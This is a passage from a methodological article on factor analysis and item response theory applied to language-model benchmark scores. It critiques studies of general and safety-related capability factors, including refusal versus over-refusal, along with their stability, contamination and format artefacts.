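| Instruction following and generation | TruthfulQA, open-ended version | BBQ (−0.32) |
| Domain question answering | BoolQ, yes/no questions (0.84); MedQA, medicine (0.80) | None |
| Social and ethical judgement | CivilComments, toxic comments (0.38); MMLU (0.33) | BIG-Bench, mixed reasoning (−0.35) |
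| Precision and fidelity | SQuALITY, long summaries (0.78); MATH (0.49) | BBQ (−0.29) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA (0.68); synthetic reasoning (0.42) | ARB, advanced reasoning (−0.33) |

Several of the names do not fit the loadings well. MMLU tests academic knowledge, but it loads on "entailment and bias" at 0.64, higher than one of the grammar tests used to justify that name. A benchmark of advanced reasoning loads negatively on "graduate-level reasoning". The evidence for "social and ethical judgement" is especially weak, since its highest loading on any task is 0.38, which means the factor accounts for only 14% of that task's variance.

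The factors may also partly reflect the format and difficulty of the tasks. Maimon and colleagues note that classification tasks dominate the first, second and sixth factors, while generation tasks dominate the third, fourth and seventh. The same model graded the generated text, which could have increased the correlations between the generation tasks. Easy tasks that most models do well on cluster in the first factor, much like the difficulty factors in psychology. A logistic or binomial model for the accuracies would help show how much of this clustering comes from curvature.

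#### The comparison with PCA

Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis with PCA and found clearly different factors. Congruence with the original eight factors ranged from 0.29 to 0.93, and the two methods' rankings of models correlated at 0.49 to 0.73. Several principal components depended mainly on a single task. But the PCA components appear to be unrotated, so varimax may explain much of the difference.

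They also compared each model's average factor score with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the rank correlation was 0.73 for principal axis factoring and 0.28 for PCA. This is weak evidence for principal axis factoring, because a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. The PCA average also depends on the signs of the components, which are arbitrary.

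#### The stability checks

| Change to the analysis | Reported angle from the eight-factor solution |
|---|---|
| Six or seven factors | 43 to 60 degrees |
| Nine or ten factors | At most 26 degrees for the original eight |
| Random removal of 30% of models, five times | Below 14 degrees |
| Removal of one task at a time | At most 2.4 degrees |

Maimon and colleagues conclude that the eight skills are distinct and stable, but the small angles suggest only that removing a few models or tasks hardly changes the space containing the factors. These are principal angles, which measure the difference between two spaces and do not depend on the axes within them, so they would be equally small if varimax produced eight different skills in every sample. Random removal also leaves most model families in the table, and removing one task leaves its close relatives.

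The factors reconstructed the scores of newer models less accurately. When Maimon and colleagues fitted them to 48 earlier models, the normalised squared error was 0.10 for those models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for up to 12 newer ones. In a separate analysis of models that convert text into numerical vectors, the first three of six factors were stable across subsets of models, but the last two differed by more than 70 degrees between subsets.

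### Naming a factor

A factor's name should fit the low loadings as well as the high ones. If a "coding" factor has high loadings on three programming benchmarks but also on a long-document test, it may reflect the ability to handle long inputs. A programming benchmark with a loading near zero would be further evidence against the name. Negative loadings also need an explanation, unless they result from a constraint or an unreversed score. When factors are correlated, a column with a zero loading on a factor can still be related to it. In the first example, the maths benchmarks have zero loadings on coding ability, but systems that are better at coding still tend to score higher on them.

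The best way to test the names is to set some columns aside before fitting the factors. After naming the factors, the analyst asks people who have seen only the names to predict which held-out columns will have high loadings. The analyst then regresses each held-out column on the factor scores, using logistic regression for pass/fail columns, and compares the results with the predictions. If five of ten held-out columns have high loadings, someone who picks five at random has a 1 in 252 chance of identifying them all. The held-out columns should include different formats, because otherwise a multiple-choice factor could be mistaken for a knowledge factor.

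Maimon and colleagues checked that different prompts and language models gave the factors consistent names. That is a weaker test, because all the names came from the same loadings. Consistent names show that the loadings lead to one interpretation, but that interpretation could still fail on new tasks.

The analyst should also publish the unrotated fit, including the intercepts, principal-axis loadings, factor scores and dispersions, and state which rotation and scaling produced the named factors. Other researchers can then try a different rotation without refitting the model. For example, they can check whether a main conclusion that coding and maths are separate abilities still holds when the factors are allowed to correlate.

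## Factors found in language-model results

Published analyses of language-model results report from one factor to eight, the number Maimon and colleagues found in 60 models. These counts conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different models and benchmarks, use either individual answers or averages, and choose the factor axes in different ways.

### Early studies of benchmark averages

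In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. They used maximum-likelihood factor analysis, which treats the scores on every task as Gaussian, and oblimin, a rotation that lets the factors correlate. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and which together accounted for 82% of the variance.

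The fit was poor, as expected with barely more rows than columns. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one with no correlated columns, was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian factor analysis that assigned each task to at most one factor produced similar groups, but it used the same 29 models.

Language modelling is the clearest of the three factors, and training differences may partly explain it. Three of its four main columns measure bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text. Eight of the 29 models had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and +0.44 with the reasoning factor. It therefore accounts for a quarter of the variation in the language-modelling factor, which partly separates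 instruction-tuned models from the rest.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 columns of scores were percentages of correct answers, and the average correlation between columns was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had planned a factor model with four abilities from research on human intelligence and a general ability above them, but it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

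They then fitted a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a group factor for the six tests of knowledge and reading. It fitted acceptably once they allowed extra correlations within three pairs of tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, its fit is weaker evidence than the success of their original plan would have been.

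Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used components to predict performance on other tasks. According to Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they applied PCA to benchmark scores and put each model's component scores into scaling laws, formulas that normally predict performance from model size. Kearns objects that the first component is mostly a proxy for size, and that PCA fits the observed benchmarks too closely to generalise well to new ones. Useful predictions are still possible, but both objections are reasons to doubt that the components are capabilities.

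### Epoch AI's index and its extensions

Epoch AI's capabilities index assumes a single factor instead of testing for one. Ho and colleagues fitted the index's underlying statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, a single capability explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

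Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single factor does not explain. Epoch AI converted scores to log-odds, filled in each missing score using the five most similar models, and applied ordinary PCA. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests computer use, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

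The method used to fill in missing scores may have strengthened this component. If a Claude model has no OSWorld score, the most similar models are probably other Claude models, so the method estimates the missing score from theirs. However, Ho and colleagues did not fill in missing scores, and the errors in their fit also suggest that Claude models are relatively strong at coding and weak with images. A difference between providers therefore seems real, although the size of the component is uncertain.

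A Bayesian extension of the index from September 2026 has four skills instead of one. It gives each benchmark a guessing floor and beta-distributed noise, allows only positive loadings, and includes groups of human test-takers alongside the models. Only 6% of the cells in its data contain a result. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of axes. They all converged on the same set only after the developers added two priors: human experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill, and new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones.

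The resulting axes were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering benchmarks. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single-factor model, which is good evidence for more than one dimension, but the evidence for these particular four is weaker. With three axes and the same priors, the runs still gave different results. The question-answering axis may also reflect the age of its benchmarks, because no frontier model has results on the eight that define it most purely.

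Including people in the table also affects the axes. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. This contrast would be weaker if the table contained only models.

### Has the general component become weaker?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer groups models by release date and applies PCA to each group's scores on MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (grade-school maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

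| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline after March 2024 to developers specialising instead of all continuing to rely on larger models and more data. The samples are too small to establish this. If the true correlation between two benchmarks is 0.90, 95% of samples of four models will give a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.998. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%. Parallel analysis did not support a second component in any group large enough to test.

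A real decline could also come from range restriction, where models are closer together in general ability without being any more specialised. If all the correlations among four benchmarks equal $r$, the first component's share is $(1+3r)/4$. For $r=0.90$ this is 92.5%, and each benchmark has nine units of shared variance for every unit of its own. If the standard deviation of general ability falls by 45%, the shared variance drops from 9 to 2.7 units. The correlation becomes 0.73 and the first component's share 80%, which match the values for April to September 2024.

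Krakauer removed a linear time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. But newer models tend to be better at everything, so removing the trend also removes much of the spread in general ability.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and interpreted the negative correlations that remained as trade-offs between abilities. These correlations averaged −0.24. However, if five benchmarks have equal loadings and equal remaining variances, removing the first component leaves an average correlation of −0.25 even without trade-offs.

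### Safety and general reasoning in BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The table gives correlations between some of the benchmark scores and the models' positions on each dimension.

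| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest (refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety axis runs from safe to unsafe, so a negative correlation means that safer models tended to score higher. MATH, for example, has a correlation of −0.41 with this axis.

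BBQ and WMDP belong to Ai2's safety suite, but both are more closely related to general reasoning. Many BBQ questions require a model to keep track of people and draw conclusions from evidence. Burnell and colleagues found a loading of 1.01 for BBQ on their reasoning factor, using older models and a different method, so this result looks reliable. Models score higher on WMDP when they know less about dangerous subjects, which explains its negative correlation with reasoning.

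Analysing individual questions also revealed differences within benchmarks that average scores could not show. WildJailbreak, a test of attempts to bypass safeguards, has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless. Success on the harmless prompts was more closely related to reasoning, and success on the harmful ones to safety. HarmBench's copyright questions were much less closely related to safety than its other questions were.

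Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions each time. This suggests the fitting procedure is stable, but not that other models or benchmarks would give the same result. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite and the other six tested reasoning, so these two dimensions are not surprising.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This does not show that two dimensions are necessary, because the simpler method ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Comparing BenchMIRT with a one-factor IRT model would have been a better test.

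### Three factors in safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera, Neil Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used the 134 models with complete scores to look for factors. They fitted a one-factor IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis with oblimin rotation on those estimates.

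One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The comparative fit index rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors to describe the data but regard only "at least two" as robust.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
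|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Refusal strictness is the most convincing factor. Models score well on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests, and these scores had correlations between −0.77 and −0.67 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model that refuses almost everything would do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and averaging the scores would hide this conflict.

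The other two factors each depend on only two benchmarks, and their names fit poorly. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness and AdvBench under contextual harm. The groups also match the scoring methods. Language models score every benchmark in the refusal group and no others, and only the two contextual-harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, use string matching. The contextual-harm factor may therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals. Rescoring all the benchmarks with the same judge would test this.

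As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to 5,055 questions. Adding a second factor improved the log-likelihood of held-out models by 0.022 per answer, a third by another 0.010 and a fourth by 0.003. The two-factor model had the best BIC. The refusal axis appeared even in the one-factor fit, with positive loadings for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and negative ones for OR-Bench-Hard, so the axis doesn't depend on fitting the benchmarks separately first.

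### A general trait across 56 MMLU subjects

Xie and colleagues start with the subjects already defined and ask how much their abilities have in common. Each model has a separate ability for each of the 56 MMLU subjects, and each question depends only on the ability for its own subject. The abilities in each subject have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Xie and colleagues define the general trait $g$ as the set of model scores that minimises

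$$\sum_{t=1}^{56}\sqrt{1-r_t^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the correlation between $g$ and the abilities in subject $t$. Each term is the sine of the angle between $g$ and that subject's abilities. It is 0 when they agree perfectly, 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.66.

The first principal component of the standardised abilities minimises the sum of the *squared* sines, so unusual subjects influence it more than they influence Xie and colleagues' general trait, which behaves more like a median than a mean. Suppose each model has the same ability in two subjects, and that ability has a correlation of 0.77 with ability in a third, an angle of 40 degrees. The first principal component is then 12 degrees away from the first two subjects, towards the third, while the general trait stays exactly in line with the first two.

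The method estimates the 56 abilities and the general trait together. It divides each subject's log-likelihood by its number of questions so that large subjects, such as professional law, do not dominate small ones. A penalty on the sum of sines makes the subjects' abilities more similar. The penalty can range from zero, which fits each subject separately, to infinity, which makes all subjects share one ability. The value selected by cross-validation was between these extremes.

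The median sine was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.994 with the general trait. College mathematics was the most distinctive subject, with a sine of 0.749, and abstract algebra, high school physics and moral scenarios were also far from the general trait. Because the penalty pulls subjects together, the reported sines probably understate some of the differences. Forcing all subjects to share one ability moved 271 of the 4,272 models down by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. These models had done particularly well in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics.

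Sharing information between subjects can also make the estimates more accurate. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 questions each, the joint method estimated subject abilities better than separate fits at every tested level of difference between subjects. It improved estimates of the general trait only slightly. The true abilities of the real models are unknown, so the MMLU analysis cannot confirm these gains directly.

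For MMLU, too, the theory does not guarantee that sharing is more accurate than fitting each subject separately. Ignoring constants, the error bound for a separate fit is $1/\sqrt{173}\approx0.08$ for a subject with the median 173 questions. Full sharing lowers this to 0.02 but adds the largest sine of any subject, which is about 0.75 (college mathematics). Sharing probably still helps, because most subjects are similar enough.

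### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Entries | Model | How the axes were fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Averages | Gaussian factor analysis | Oblimin | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Averages | Gaussian bifactor model | Loadings fixed at zero | General factor and one group factor |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Averages | Logistic curve, least squares | One benchmark sets the scale | One factor, by assumption |
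| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Log-odds of averages | PCA | Principal axes | General component and a borderline provider component |
| Four-skill extension | Models and human groups, 6% of cells | Averages | Logistic curve, beta noise | Positive loadings and priors | Four factors |
| Krakauer | 22 models, 4 benchmarks; 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Averages | PCA | Principal axes | One component |
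| Ai2 | 100 models, over 34,000 questions | Pass/fail | Multidimensional IRT | Not reported | Two factors |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models, 8 benchmarks | Pass/fail | IRT, then factor analysis | Oblimin | At least two factors, probably three |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,272 models, 13,232 questions | Pass/fail | IRT with a penalty | One ability per subject | General trait and 56 subject abilities |

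Some of the disagreement is only about which axes to use to describe the same results. Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors, and a general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.43 on language modelling and 0.51 on reasoning reproduces the correlations between them. Their results can therefore be described equally well as one general ability with two more specific ones.

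Benchmark choice has a larger effect. A study without bits-per-byte columns is unlikely to find a language-modelling factor. Ai2 found one safety dimension in a mixture of safety and reasoning benchmarks, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split safety into more than one dimension because they analysed only safety benchmarks. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in Krakauer's five tests of knowledge, maths and code, but about half in Epoch AI's analysis, which also covers video, games and computer use.

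A long time span also widens the spread in general ability, which is why Krakauer's general component looks stronger when all periods are combined. Families of related models and differences in model size can distort the correlations too.

Analysing averages and analysing individual questions can lead to different conclusions, even for the same benchmark. Accuracies on MMLU subjects are highly correlated, which suggests a single factor. But Xie and colleagues, like Takayama and Shimizu, estimated a discrimination of zero for many individual questions (2,589, or nearly 20% of the total). On average, models answered 17% of these correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and better models tended to do slightly worse. This pattern is hard to see in the averages because they mostly reflect the other 80% of questions.

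### Which factors could be artefacts of a Gaussian model

The general factor is unlikely to be an artefact of treating bounded scores as Gaussian. Curved relationships and differences in difficulty usually weaken the correlations between tests, so correcting for them should make a general factor stronger. Xie and colleagues also found a strong shared direction using a logistic model of individual answers.

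Smaller factors that separate easy tests from hard ones are more doubtful. In Ilić and Gignac's data, average accuracy was 50–74% on the six knowledge and reading tests but 18–43% on the five maths tests, so their group factor could reflect difficulty as well as subject. Most of the maths tests had four answer options and averages not far above 25%, so weaker models were probably guessing on many questions.

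Krakauer's second component has the same problem. Its loadings are 0.62 for GSM8K, 0.34 for HumanEval, 0.04 for MMLU, −0.43 for MATH and −0.56 for GPQA. This order runs roughly from the easiest benchmark to the hardest. Krakauer interprets the component as a contrast between execution and reasoning, but ordinary PCA could produce the same pattern from a single ability. A binomial fit with guessing floors would help distinguish the explanations in both studies.

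Curvature cannot fully explain Epoch AI's provider component. The lowest-scoring models on this component include both the weak GPT-4o-mini (1.66 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues) and the strong GPT-5 (2.65), while the Claude models at the other end have intermediate capabilities. Curvature creates this pattern. But GPT-4o (1.77) and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) are at opposite ends of the component, and a smooth function of general capability cannot separate two models of such similar capability so widely.

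Bits per byte has no ceiling like the one on accuracy, so such a ceiling cannot explain the language-modelling factor. This criticism also does not apply to the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because that conflict appears in a logistic model of pass/fail answers. Xie and colleagues' distinctive maths subjects are an intermediate case. Their logistic model avoids the Gaussian assumption but has no guessing floor, and these subjects are among the hardest.

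None of these studies fits pass/fail and continuous results together with a suitable distribution for each. Burnell and colleagues combine accuracies with bits per byte, but use one Gaussian model for both. The safety benchmarks would be good for testing a mixed likelihood, because TruthfulQA's scoring converts a continuous measure of text similarity to pass or fail. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, a median of 25% of TruthfulQA results changed, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Part of this difference probably comes from answers close to the threshold, where a small change in wording can reverse the result. Fitting the similarity scores as continuous columns and the other benchmarks as pass/fail would show whether the truthfulness factor becomes clearer or disappears.

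## Testing whether a factor is a capability

A factor shows that the results in some columns rise and fall together across systems. A shared capability would cause this, but so would anything else that differs between systems and affects several columns at once. The effects of these other causes are already in the results, so a better distribution or rotation cannot remove them, and the analyst has to test for them separately.

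### Other causes of a factor

Differences in model size or release date are enough to create a general factor. Suppose coding and maths ability each have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.64. The resulting factor reflects a real pattern, since larger models tend to be better at both, but training a model on more maths might do nothing for its coding.

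Shared ancestry also makes columns vary together. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include 869 distinct checkpoints, or saved versions, and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Models also seem to inherit some scores more directly than others. When *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the scores of models derived from a common base, averaging the scores of related models worked better than matrix factorisation on GPQA and MuSR, but worse on IFEval. If fine-tuned models keep their parents' GPQA and MuSR scores while their IFEval scores change, GPQA and MuSR will vary by family and may form their own factor.

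Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, can raise a whole group of scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are not in their input. On a music-harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although the task instructions do not mention them. If some developers train on the same five public benchmarks, those five could form a factor regardless of what they test. One sign of this would be a factor that loads much more on the public tasks than on slightly altered versions of them.

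Models can also differ in how much practice they have had with a type of task, even if they have never seen the test. One remedy is to train every model on the task before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, for reasoning tasks, the same base model can get substantially different scores depending on the training set, so it proposes a version of this remedy that needs no training set.

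Finally, evaluators may use different prompts, scaffolds or scoring methods, like the two sources of MMLU results that Takayama and Shimizu combined.

### Building model size into the factors

Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier factor analyses mistook model size for a capability. Kearns fitted five factors to the accuracies of 4,395 models on 19 BBH subtasks, with and without a term that makes each factor depend on the log of the parameter count. Kearns fitted both versions to the raw accuracies and to log-odds corrected for guessing. The table gives three of the four fits. Communal variance is the variance that the factors explain together, and RMSEA measures misfit.

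| Scores | Size included | Largest factors' shares of communal variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracies | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor split when Kearns switched to log-odds, and adding size after that changed almost nothing. The table therefore does not support Kearns's conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. Adding size did improve AIC and BIC, but this only confirms that size helps predict scores.

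The split does not disprove a general ability either, since rotation can turn one general factor into several correlated ones. In the fit that includes size, size accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three largest factors. Their shared dependence on size would alone give the first two a correlation of about 0.46.

In a simpler and more informative calculation, Kearns's thesis removes each subtask's fitted relationship with parameter count and measures the correlations that remain. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parameter count therefore explains some of the general factor, but most of it remains. The remainder could still reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't measure how much data a model was trained on.

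Kearns also tested whether the factors predict performance on new tasks. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to the held-out subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the factors with size, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. Both sets of capability estimates predicted much better than size alone, which is good evidence that they contain information beyond size.

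The advantage over PCA is much less certain. The factors were better on 12 of 19 subtasks, but one subtask, temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the average difference. Kearns's t-test gives p = 0.637. A paired test would suit these results better, but it still gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns also fitted the factors to log-odds and the principal components to raw accuracies, so the comparison changes both the method and the input data.

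### A stable relationship with size

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues relate size to factors estimated from individual answers. Their data cover more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They fitted a general factor and one factor per benchmark, then regressed the factor scores on the logarithm of size, controlling for the type of training and for who contributed the model. They summarise how consistent the effect of size is with a slope reliability,

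$$R=\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the slopes. The reliability was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw scores.

Hardy and colleagues note that the two figures are not directly interchangeable, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for latent factors than it looks. For raw scores, $\tau^2$ includes differences in slope between benchmarks. The latent model assigns those differences to the benchmark factors, so they do not reduce the reliability of the general factor. Terms involving benchmarks make up 53% of the slope variance for raw scores, and dropping them alone would raise the reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70.

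High slope reliability is also not evidence that the general factor is a capability, because a factor that measured only model size would have a perfectly reliable slope.

Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random, and the more flexible factor structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark factors measure what the benchmarks' names suggest. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for the type of training and tuning. The contributor share probably reflects differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard does not record.

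The choice between raw scores and the general factor also matters most at the top of the ranking. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed there when ranked by the general factor, but only one model in the top 1% did. The analysis can't show which ranking is more accurate.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

If a factor or benchmark measures reasoning, it should agree closely with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and less closely with measures of other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and labelled each remaining benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure.

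For every pair of benchmarks, they fitted one IRT model with a shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used AUC to compare how well the two models predicted hidden answers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
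| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helps less than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other, so these results do not support treating knowledge and reasoning as two abilities. Model rankings led to the same conclusion for most capability benchmarks, with summarisation as the exception. The main findings also held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

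However, the models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Across that range, even quite separate skills could produce similar rankings. Two abilities can be closely correlated and still be distinguishable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimates a correlation of 0.965 between ability in STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and maths) and ability in other subjects, yet using two abilities predicted held-out answers better than using one.

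The apparent separation of refusal and over-refusal in the table may also be misleading, because the shared-ability model cannot represent their inverse relationship unless the analyst first reverses one of the scores. Generalised PCA could describe both with a single factor whose loadings have opposite signs, like the refusal-strictness factor in the safety benchmarks.

### Testing for a format factor

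Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks resemble each other because of how they are scored. They regressed the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response graded by a language model. A shared format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the one for concept was slightly negative.

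This is strong evidence that scoring can create a factor, but the concepts are not evenly spread across the formats, so differences between concepts may cause some of the effect. Mixed tables are especially prone to this problem because their continuous columns are often ratings from the same grader.

To find out whether continuous columns cluster together regardless of what they measure, the analyst needs to measure each ability in both formats. This is the idea behind the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Suppose a table has pass/fail and continuous tasks for both coding and maths. Suppose also that ability accounts for 50% of the variance in each column's natural parameter, format accounts for 30%, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.4.

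| Pair of columns | Correlation with a format effect | Correlation without one |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Different ability, different format | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The difference between the last two rows is the evidence for a format factor. With the format effect, a coding task is as closely related to a maths task in the same format as to another coding task in a different format. If every continuous column measured summarisation and every pass/fail column measured coding, no analysis of the table could separate format from ability.

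Song, Westerhuis and Smilde (2019), in *Separating common (global and local) and distinct variation*, provide a form of generalised PCA that suits this test. The analyst divides the columns into blocks, here one for each format, and the method adds a penalty for each block's loadings on each factor:

$$\lambda\sqrt{J_l}\,\log\left(1+\frac{\lVert b_{lk}\rVert}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $b_{lk}$ contains the loadings of block $l$ on factor $k$, $J_l$ is the number of columns in the block, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ control the strength and shape of the penalty. The penalty rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so it removes weak blocks from a factor but barely shrinks strong ones. A factor that keeps loadings only in the continuous block, across several subjects, is probably a format factor. Song and colleagues warn against fixing the zeros and refitting without a penalty, because the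 pass/fail loadings can then easily go to infinity.

### Simulate known factors and recover them

The first check is whether the method could find the factors if they existed. The analyst simulates tables like the real one, as in parallel analysis, but compares the fitted loadings and factor scores with those used to generate the tables. Song, Westerhuis and colleagues (2018) tested their method this way in *Generalized simultaneous component analysis of binary and quantitative data*. Their simulations included noisy data and binary columns in which one result was much more common than the other, and evaluation tables often have both problems.

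Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, show why this check is necessary. They took question parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using three IRT models. The simulations were meant to reflect that benchmarks have fewer test-takers than human tests, far more questions, and abilities that are often not normally distributed.

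They compared four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random sets of plausible parameters; variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the parameters with a simpler one; and a neural estimator from *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which has separate networks for the models and the questions.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Those that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable question parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The question parameters include the loadings, so the factor names may be unreliable too. An analyst with 50 systems and 5,000 tasks may face both problems, and fitting several factors needs more data than fitting one ability.

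Simulation can also overstate how well a method works. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates sparse results with biased gaps, but acknowledges that its data follow the same type of IRT model that it fits. A second simulation should therefore violate some of the fitted model's assumptions, for example by adding guessing, clustered abilities or families of similar models.

The check fails if the fit merges two simulated factors, splits one, or gives loadings with low congruence to the true loadings. If the same failure occurs in most simulated tables, the analyst should not interpret the corresponding factor in the real table.

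### Resample by model family

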